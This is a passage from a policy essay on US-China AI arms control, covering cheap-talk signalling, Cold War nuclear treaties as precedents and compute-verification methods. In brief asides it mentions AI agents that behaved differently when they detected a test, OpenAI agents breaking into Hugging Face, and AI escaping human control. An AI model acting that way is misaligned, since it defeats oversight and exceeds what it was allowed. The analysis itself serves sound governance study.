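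### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a problem in 1990 that applies even to the first, friendlier game. Suppose China has privately decided to race. It gets 2 if the United States races too and 3 if the United States shows restraint. China therefore wants American restraint whatever it plans to do itself, and it will promise restraint in either case, so the United States can learn very little from the promise.

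The objection applies equally to American promises, but it has limits. In the first game, a state that expects the other side to believe its promise does better by keeping it, because mutual restraint yields 4 and cheating yields 3. Laboratory tests of Aumann's idea, published by Gary Charness in 2000, found that messages sent before people chose helped them reach the better outcome. But the volunteers played for small sums and knew the payoffs. Washington and Beijing don't know each other's payoffs, and either government's might secretly be those of the second game.

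Suppose an American official starts with a 50 per cent estimate that China would restrain itself. Suppose also that China would issue warnings like Xi's with 90 per cent probability if it meant to restrain itself, and with 80 per cent probability if it meant to race, because the warnings require no sacrifice and please developing countries. Hearing them should raise the official's estimate only to about 53 per cent, well short of 2/3. To raise it from 50 per cent to above 2/3, the official would need evidence more than twice as likely to appear if China meant to restrain itself as if it meant to race.

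### Acts that would tell the two apart

Promises are more informative when they require a sacrifice. In the first game, a state that intends to show restraint gains 2 points if the other side believes it, since it gets 4 instead of 2. A state that has decided to race gains only 1 point from being believed, so giving up 1.5 points to be believed would be worthwhile only for the state that intends restraint.

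Expense alone does not work against a state in the second game. That state gains 3 points by deceiving its rival, and could afford to pay more for belief than an honest state could. The useful acts are therefore those that cost little if a country really does restrain and a lot if it goes on racing. For China, they might include:

- **Letting outside evaluators work inside a leading laboratory.** A restraining China would lose some commercial secrecy, and a racing China would risk exposure. Whether the evaluators could see enough is a question of verification.
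- **Passing a binding law that covers research inside companies, with the power to stop a training run.** It would slow Chinese developers whether or not Washington responded. A China that planned to race could still exempt military or state laboratories, so foreign readers should look at the exemptions first.
- **Reporting an embarrassing Chinese failure through the incident channel before anyone else finds it.** One report would prove little about future limits, but it would show that Beijing will accept some loss of face for the sake of safety.
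- **Negotiating limits while American chip controls stay in force.** This would be the most direct answer to the sceptics, because a government that wanted only the chips would have no reason to agree. It would also be hard for Chinese leaders to defend at home after they have called the country's right to development a red line.

Refusing to publish the weights of a dangerous model would be a more ambiguous signal. It would protect people from misuse and leave a Chinese company with fewer users, but a country that meant to race might also withhold its best models.

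By early December 2026, China had not publicly done any of these things. The law is the most likely to come first, because Beijing has already promised to speed up AI legislation.

Beijing also has to judge Washington's intent, and Trump has given it little reason for confidence. He told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that "frankly I want to keep it that way". Some American companies have gone further than their government. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators embedded in the company, and that a White House accord on superintelligence encouraged similar steps across the industry. Chinese officials could fairly reply that Anthropic accepted these evaluators while asking Washington to restrict China's access to chips. An American offer to limit both countries' laboratories equally, starting on the same day, would be much harder for them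 to dismiss.

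## US-Soviet nuclear arms control as a model for AI

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other for more than forty years, yet they installed a hotline, promised to report nuclear accidents, capped their missiles and eventually let each other's inspectors watch the gates of missile factories. Advocates of AI limits often cite this record as evidence that rivals can jointly restrain a dangerous technology. But each agreement worked for particular reasons, not all of which apply to AI.

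### Who makes the comparison

Most people who compare AI to nuclear technology are American. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) says that leading machine-learning scientists signed a letter ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that Sam Altman suggested an AI version of the commission that regulates American nuclear plants. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* says that Bill Gates likened the two technologies in 2019, but argues that AI has too many uses for the comparison to guide policy. Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) argued that he should get Xi's promise about nuclear weapons in writing and verify it with "the same rigor we once used for warhead counts".

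These writers draw on different nuclear precedents. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay written with James McKeon, points out that AI specialists often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects a country's civilian nuclear programme for signs that someone is diverting material to make bombs. In arms control, two states check each other's compliance with an agreement. Altman and Guterres had regulators and agencies in mind, and only RealClearWire's warhead counts come from the US-Soviet treaties.

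No Chinese ambassador appears to have proposed those treaties as a model. Xie Feng used Cold War vocabulary to criticise Washington when he rejected an "arms race", as quoted in *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*. Fu Cong did not mention nuclear weapons in Xinhua's account of his November speech. Chinese state media have reason to dislike the comparison. In August 2026, People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* discussed an American commentary that contrasted "nuclear weapons" and "nuclear energy" as paths for AI. The Party newspaper associated the weapons path with strict control and the energy path with openness and sharing, and replied that AI should benefit everyone. A Chinese official who thinks this way may see a proposal to treat AI like nuclear weapons as an attempt to keep it from China.

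The Chinese government treats AI as part of arms control. The State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, calls AI, outer space and cyberspace a "new focus of strategic security". Jiang notes that no earlier Chinese white paper on arms control had given these fields their own chapter. The chapter opens by calling for a leading UN role and universal participation, a very different approach from private negotiations between the US and the Soviet Union.

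Chinese scholars are more willing to use nuclear precedents. In September 2026 Liao Fan, who directs an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in the state-run *Guangming Daily* that countries could explore mechanisms inspired by nuclear non-proliferation to monitor AI misuse and share information about it. ChinaTechNews.com summarised the article under the headline *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) and attributed the demand to Beijing. This summary overstates the article, because Liao is a scholar and was writing about criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, not about limits on what states build.

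Two other Chinese publications come closer to the US-Soviet model. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, praises the superpowers' "verifiable confidence-building measures" and wants similar measures for AI, cyberspace and space. An essay from Tsinghua University's security centre (Tsinghua CISS) lists hotlines and arms control agreements among the useful lessons of the Cold War, but describes a sweeping framework as probably unrealistic for now and recommends small practical steps instead.

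### Forty years of agreements

| Agreement | What it restrained | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | All atomic weapons and fuel | An international authority that owned the dangerous plants |
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | Regular test messages |
| Accident agreement, 1971 | Nothing; it required warnings | Partly, by comparing a warning with radar and satellite data |
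| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Conduct of ships and aircraft | Each captain could see the other ship |
| SALT I, 1972 | Number of missile launchers | Satellites |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No agreed means |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles of certain ranges | Satellites and inspectors on site |

The first attempt was the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards, and that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had about nine and would destroy them only after the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first. The UN's atomic energy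 commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation and went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's offer resembles American proposals for both countries to slow AI development while chip controls stay in place. Under both, the country that is behind has to stop catching up now in return for the leader's promise to share control later.

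The next agreement was much less ambitious. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct teletype line, which opened on 30 August. Operators tested it every hour. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

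The two governments also tried in 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the talks stalled over the number of on-site inspections, which were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, not the advice of seismic experts. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders, but still allowed underground tests.

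In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They also promised to report signs of interference with their missile warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war, and to give advance notice of missile launches beyond their own territory in the other's direction. No inspector could force either side to admit an accident, but each had its own radars and satellites. If one side had given a false explanation of something both had seen, the other would have had less reason to believe its later messages.

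Soviet and American warships shadowed each other closely, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns at passing ships and from shining searchlights at their bridges. It did not reduce the size of either navy. Officers from both sides met every year to review complaints, using photographs and charts, and kept meeting through most of the crises of the early 1980s.

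SALT I, signed the next day, set the first limits on the superpowers' long-range missiles. An interim agreement froze land-based launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. A separate treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles. Satellites made these limits possible because analysts could use them to count missile silos, which are large, slow to dig and impossible to move. Both governments agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

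Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and the negotiators did not limit warheads. Both countries therefore stayed within the limits on missiles while rapidly increasing their number of warheads by putting more on each missile. The American Minuteman III carried three, and the largest Soviet missile later carried up to ten.

Fifteen years later the two sides allowed much closer checks. In the INF Treaty of December 1987 they agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each side could make twenty short-notice inspections a year for the first three years. Each could also keep up to thirty inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to watch the gates around the clock. The factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, was still building a permitted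 missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, so the Americans installed a machine to X-ray the rail cars leaving the plant. Panda calls this kind of verification "extremely intrusive" and contrasts it with the global network of sensors that detects nuclear tests from a distance.

A total ban made inspection easier because a single missile of a banned type was a violation, so inspectors did not need to know how many the other country owned. The treaty still failed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a new missile in the banned range. Panda thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification have usually been political, though the available technology has also limited it.

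### The ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were its three depositary governments. The convention did not provide for inspectors or routine checks. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

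Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded their secret biological weapons programme. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

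American analysts suspected a weapons leak from the start, but satellite images could not confirm it because a vaccine plant looks much like a weapons plant. AI would present the same difficulty, since a data centre training a model to attack power grids looks from above like one training a model to translate text. An AI treaty that both governments signed but neither could verify would be much closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the INF Treaty, and the convention's record is a strong reason not to treat a signature as proof of restraint.

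### How AI differs from missiles

Counting is harder with AI because a dangerous model is a file. At one byte per parameter, Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. A government that agreed to a limit of ten such models could copy an eleventh in an afternoon. Most proposals limit compute instead because chips and data centres are much easier to count, but compute is an indirect measure, as launchers were in 1972. Better algorithms would let a developer get more from the permitted compute, just as multiple warheads let generals get more from a permitted missile.

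Rapid progress widens that loophole. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, then after five years, the length of the SALT I freeze, a developer who never exceeded a fixed ceiling could get results that would have required about 180 times as much compute at the start. Negotiators could lower the ceiling each year, but they would have to agree each time, and the SALT I talks took two and a half years.

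Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people often exaggerate this obstacle. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, it says, so an agreement reached now would cover military uses that change over years rather than months. This is persuasive for AI in nuclear command, where a new system needs training, doctrine and extensive testing before anyone relies on it. The argument does not apply to limits on frontier models, because a company can use a better model for research the same week it finishes training it.

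Civilian use is a more basic problem. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and governments handle the overlap by tracking the material that can go into a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, so its inspectors know roughly how large a diversion they must be able to detect. Plutonium also has to be separated from a reactor's fuel before it can be used in a weapon, whereas an AI model that finds software flaws for a bank can find them for a criminal without any similar step. Abolishing intermediate-range missiles did not affect the civilian economy, because the two countries had almost no use for them except war, but a ceiling on AI training would affect medicine, software and much else.

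Private ownership of AI is less of an obstacle to arms control than people often suppose. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors were stationed for years at a missile factory in Magna, Utah, that belonged to a private company, Hercules. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. But Hercules built missiles to government order and would stop when the orders stopped, while AI companies have their own money and customers. The Center for American Progress describes "dual AI races" in which each country's laboratories also compete fiercely among themselves. A president who signed an agreement limiting AI would need a law to make companies obey it. Perry World House sees one advantage in private ownership, because companies have already published some of their testing methods and negotiators could refer to these without exposing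 military secrets.

#### Equality, and the fear of losing for good

Lack of parity may be the difference that most weakens the analogy. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even if the other struck first, so a few hundred extra missiles would have given neither much advantage. Daley argues that some arms control agreements rested partly on both sides accepting this, and that an AI race might offer no similar basis. If a large enough lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to give it up. Daley therefore calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic", meaning that negotiators can learn from it how to think about verification, but not whether the other side wants a deal.

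The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that an effective agreement is impossible as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear American reprisals for violating the agreement. Salib likewise expects China to refuse permanent second place. The Soviet response to the Baruch Plan supports both views.

But some nuclear limits did not require parity. When the two sides signed the partial test ban in 1963, the United States had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. Soviet leaders accepted the ban because it applied equally to both countries and let them keep building weapons. Parity seems to matter most for ceilings on each side's strength, and much less for bans on what either side may do. A shared ban on letting AI start a cyberattack, for example, could suit two countries of unequal strength, but a cap on compute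 would have to specify whether the weaker country could catch up first.

#### Danger to the builder

The main reason AI could turn out to be easier to limit than nuclear weapons is that an AI system that escaped human control could harm its builder before it harmed anyone else. A missile in its silo endangers its owner mainly through enemy retaliation or an accident. This difference ought to make restraint easier, because each country would want to avoid such an AI system even if its rival had promised nothing. Beijing's warnings about AI depend on the same difference.

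The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is a reason to doubt how far this self-interest goes. The leak killed Soviet citizens in a Soviet city, and the programme went on growing. The people in charge evidently thought that better safety procedures would prevent another leak, and they feared that the Americans were still making such weapons in secret. AI developers could reason the same way after an AI escaped, particularly if it did little damage. Self-interest leads to restraint only when leaders believe that no available safeguard is good enough.

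| How AI differs from missiles | What this does to limits on AI | What it does to hotlines and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Models are files that anyone can copy | Serious harm: a cap on models is almost uncheckable | Little, since nobody has to count anything |
| Most uses are civilian | Serious harm: a cap has large economic costs | Some: more incidents will look ambiguous |
| Companies build the systems | Moderate harm: a government needs a domestic law first | Serious harm if companies report late |
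| The technology changes quickly | Serious harm: ceilings go out of date | Little, if negotiators define incidents by their effects |
| One side is ahead and may stay ahead | Serious harm to caps, less to shared rules of conduct | None |
| The builder may be the first victim | Helps | Helps, though admitting a failure is embarrassing |

This mainly undermines limits on what a country may build. Hotlines and accident warnings can work even between unequal rivals that keep building as fast as they like, because these measures require only that both sides want to avoid an unintended war.

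### China's own record on nuclear arms control

The United States also has little experience of negotiating arms limits with China. China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons, and for decades its officials have said that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, repeated this to a UN committee on 16 October 2026. He said that the state with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Li named no country, but he mocked an American slogan in the same sentence, which suggests he meant the United States. By most independent estimates, Russia has slightly more warheads than the United States.

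The relative sizes of the arsenals give the position a reasonable basis. China had about 600 warheads in early 2025, while Russia and the United States each had more than 5,000, including old ones awaiting dismantlement. An equal percentage cut would preserve the ratio, and a freeze would make China's inferiority permanent. But China weakens its case by rapidly building up its arsenal while it waits. The Arms Control Association found that the 2025 white paper neither acknowledged nor explained this buildup, though the paper did blame American missile defence for worsening the strategic balance.

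That build-up helped end the treaties that others now hold up as a model. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House attributes the failure of efforts to extend it mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the permitted arsenal was too small given China's growing one. It doubts that anyone can adapt a system built for two superpowers to three. The Arms Control Association says all three countries are now trying to improve their arsenals.

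Beijing blames Washington for the stalemate. On 8 October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who runs the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said that the United States was "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that in the same speech he said countries should not use military AI to seek "absolute military superiority" and should avoid an AI arms race. He listed four principles for military AI, none of which involves numbers: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation.

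If Chinese negotiators carried the "largest first" rule over to AI, they would ask the United States to cut its compute before China accepted any limit, and no American government would agree. Chinese officials have not publicly made that demand. In 2026 they said both countries should act "jointly", which is already more flexible than their nuclear position. It may help that China is a close second in AI but a distant third in nuclear weapons.

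Chinese ideas about transparency would be a harder problem. The white paper, as printed in China Daily, calls the country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first "the most practical measure of transparency". A commentary in China Daily says more generally that genuine transparency lies more in policies than in revealing sensitive data. This view has some merit, since a weak country that publishes the location of its missiles invites an attack on them. But a pledge only states intent, and the United States and the Soviet Union were able to cut their missiles because they exchanged data and verified it through inspections. A Chinese delegation with this outlook might offer a promise about frontier AI when the Americans wanted an inventory of chips.

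China has nevertheless accepted some limits and inspections on equal terms. It admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. Neither country has ratified the treaty, but by signing it China agreed to stop testing despite having far less testing experience. China and Russia have also signed an agreement to notify each other of missile launches, and in September 2024 China warned several countries before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. These precedents suggest that Beijing is more likely to accept a rule that applies identically to everyone than separate limits for each country.

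### What Washington and Beijing could copy

Lonergan classes the 2026 AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, comparable to the more modest Cold War measures. They would not restrain either country's progress or change the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. CNAS suggested such measures for military AI in January 2021, but warned that today's international competition differs from the Cold War's.

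Some American sceptics would go no further than measures like these. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, favours talks and voluntary norms, opposes binding commitments, and cites the Cold War hotline in support. The history only partly supports that argument. The hotline did not limit weapons, but it rested on a signed memorandum with a technical annex, and the 1971 accident agreement was binding. A binding agreement can set out who must warn whom, and about what, without restricting what either side builds.

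The 1971 agreement is also the closest precedent for the proposals that Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang published with Brookings in September 2026. According to Baptista and Chen, either government could use the military hotline that Jiang wants to explain whether strange behaviour by one of its AI systems was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. American and Soviet negotiators chose nearly the same categories for nuclear accidents. Their clause on interference with warning systems would cover the case that worries both Sisson and Jiang, an uncontrolled AI agent in a nuclear command network, without requiring a definition of AI. The affected government would report the interference and ask for an explanation. Washington and Beijing have never signed an equivalent, and adapting that clause would be quicker than agreeing on what "meaningful human control" means.

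Jiang's proposed red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems also has a precedent. In SALT I, both sides promised not to interfere with each other's surveillance satellites, because each felt safer when the other could monitor it. The promise worked partly because a country would notice at once if someone blinded its satellite. An intruder can stay inside a computer network for months before anybody notices, so Jiang's red line would be harder to verify, and each side would suspect the other of preparing to cross it.

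China might not answer a hotline call in a crisis. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message on the US-Soviet hotline himself in June 1967, but the American record with China is much worse. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in 2001. The separate telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice of a call, and an AI agent could do a great deal in that time.

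Soviet leaders wanted a way to talk after they nearly went to war over Cuba. Chinese officials have been more reluctant, often treating communication as a favour they can withdraw when Washington offends them. They may also think that the United States would take more risks near China's coast if it expected a telephone call to defuse any crisis. That reasoning would be weaker if an AI agent escaped human control, because neither government would have intended the escape and refusing to talk would harm both.

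In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue on AI incidents modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which China has already accepted. Under that agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, much as American and Soviet officers did after 1972. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value in them. The maritime talks are a fair model, but they are fragile. Beijing cancelled them in August 2022 in protest at then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

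Tsinghua's Sun Chenghao sees little prospect of limits on anything more sensitive soon, citing the difficulty of verification and the lack of strategic trust. Sun suggests that the two governments first cooperate on assessing non-military risks. American and Soviet scientists tackled verification more directly in 1988, when each side used its own instruments to measure an explosion at the other's nuclear test site. They wanted to find out whether they could check a limit that both governments had doubts about. Chinese and American engineers could run a similar trial on one data centre in each country, years before anyone wrote a treaty.

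### Other models: behaviour and disease

At China's main defence conference in September, Francesca Giovannini of Harvard's Kennedy School said negotiators used to count missiles and warheads, and asked, "But how do you trace AI?" She suggested "behavioral arms control", which would regulate what countries do rather than the technology itself (Xu, 2026, *Harvard expert on behavioral arms control, China-US ties at Xiangshan Forum*).

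The Incidents at Sea agreement shows that behavioural rules can work. They also avoid the problems of counting and parity, and are the kind of equal rule that China has accepted before. But a cyberattack may be much harder to attribute than a captain aiming a gun at a Soviet ship in plain view, and governments would often argue about who had misbehaved. Behavioural rules are also designed for deliberate acts. OpenAI did not order its agents to break into Hugging Face, so a rule against ordering such attacks would not have covered the break-in. To reduce the risk of losing control, negotiators would have to regulate practices inside laboratories, such as how a company tests a model or contains it during training, and rivals cannot observe those from outside any better than they can observe the model.

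Y. Tony Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, compares AI risk to a biological threat and argues that the Moscow hotline is a suitable model for only part of the problem. Nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, are kept in known places and are controlled through chains of command, whereas most AI risk is not like this. As evidence of how models spread, Yang cites OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach many models through one service. Chinese models went from a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Press accounts that Yang cites describe the new incident channel as, for now, an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng. A call between two officials could explain a stray missile, but it would be less useful against a flaw in an open-weight model that thousands of companies in eighty countries had already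 installed.

Disease control has better tools for that danger than arms control does. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that identifies a possible international health emergency must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Laboratories share samples so that others can develop tests and vaccines. An AI equivalent would require governments to report dangerous failures to a common body, which would pass the technical details to anyone running the same model. It would include the many countries that use AI without building it, and it would not require judging whether the United States or China was ahead.

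The comparison with outbreak reporting has its own weaknesses. Outbreak reporting also depends on governments admitting bad news, and China did not report the SARS outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003, about three months after the first cases. Unlike viruses, some AI agents have behaved differently when they detected a test.

A reporting system also does not limit what anyone may create. Biologists' experience with dangerous research is more relevant here. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two other respiratory viruses deadlier or more contagious. It chose which work to pause by the likely result rather than the size of the laboratory, and the pause lasted until December 2017. The pause applied only to federally funded research. An American president could not rely on the same method to pause self-improving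 AI, because most of the companies doing the work do not depend on federal grants.

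## What blocks a binding agreement on frontier AI

A binding limit on frontier AI would need a way for each government to find out whether the other is cheating, which the Biological Weapons Convention never had. Most proposals start with chips, because a large training run takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that a developer's declared training runs are what the developer says they are. They also have to confirm that nobody is running anything undeclared, whether in a data centre they know about or in one they don't.

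### Checking the chips that people declare

A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip from the day it left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is feasible because a few companies dominate production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

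No international registry of frontier AI chips exists, but the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of them, though it looked only for large sites.

Inspectors could count chips by visiting the buildings that house them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes physical visits as established but invasive, and video tours directed by an auditor as relatively established. It also describes a newer method, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server.

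An inspector who knows where a chip is still does not know what it is computing. With on-chip reporting, the chip would keep a protected log of its work. Some of the security features this needs are already common, but Baker and colleagues list serious unsolved problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. A Chinese inspector would have to trust a log from an American chip, which would be difficult given that China's internet regulator summoned the American chip maker Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

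Equipment outside the chip might be easier to trust, since both sides could examine it first. One method would work roughly like this:

1. The developer hands over sealed records of its code, its data and snapshots of the model during training.
2. Inspectors pick a stretch of the training at random and rerun it on a small cluster that both sides trust.
3. If the rerun produces the next snapshot, the developer probably described that stretch honestly.
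4. Power meters show how much computing the whole building did. If the declared work needs 70 megawatts and the chips drew 100, the developer has something to explain.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of examining each chip. The method would provide raw evidence of how a developer used its declared chips, but it is not meant to find undeclared ones.

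| Method | What the other side would learn | Status in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Proposal | Chips sold before the registry began |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Established technique, but no US-China agreement allows it for AI | Exposes commercial and military secrets |
| Satellite images | Where the large data centres are | In use | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
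| Power records | Who uses a lot of electricity steadily | Utilities hold the records | Needs the other country's utilities to cooperate |
| Location by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | New | Works only on chips that answer |
| On-chip reporting | What a chip has computed | Some components exist | Trust in the chip's designer |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether declared work explains all the activity | Mostly proposals | Engineers have yet to build or test much of it |
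| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Whatever insiders know | Available now | Depends on who talks |

Baker and colleagues conclude that a determined state could probably bypass the on-chip and external devices until engineers make much more progress. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes informants severely.

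### Finding the chips that people hide

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden data centres would be the first part of verification to fail. Their argument starts with the heat that data centres produce. A data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips (the H100 was Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023) would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so several on such a small building stand out in a satellite image.

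A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. In one small test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Power records fail in a similar way. Unlike offices, data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American energy statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

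Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that around a million chips worldwide have no traceable owner. This is an upper bound on what someone could have hidden, and most are probably scattered among small companies.

### A worked example: 290,000 chips

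Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^27 operations, the ceiling in two of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare. An H100-class chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume it averages 40 per cent of that rate.

- Each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
- A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so each chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in that time.
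- Dividing 10^27 by that figure gives about 290,000 chips.

At about one kilowatt per chip, the site would draw 290 megawatts, which would be hard to hide, so a treaty with this ceiling would be fairly easy to police on the day it took effect. The untraced million chips would be enough for three such runs, but only if someone could bring them together undetected.

The ceiling does not stay useful for long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from MIRI, cites a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the example.

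| Years after signing | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 96,000 | 96 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 3.6 megawatts |

After one year, a developer could legally train a model as capable as those the treaty was meant to prevent, because the run would take only a third of the permitted operations. The cluster needed would also be small enough that a government might conceal it, and by the fourth year it would be too small for satellites to find reliably. A developer willing to wait could use fewer chips from the start, since 79,000 could finish the original run in a year. A treaty would therefore have to limit total operations as well as cluster size.

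Negotiators could account for the decline by having the treaty divide the ceiling by three every year, without further talks. That would solve the legal problem for as long as the trend held, but not the detection problem. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

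MIRI proposes a much lower ceiling and a ban on some research. Its draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the ceiling in the example, and requires coalition authorities to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could legally train another model like it. In the example, 290 chips could reach MIRI's ceiling in a hundred days, so the draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach it.

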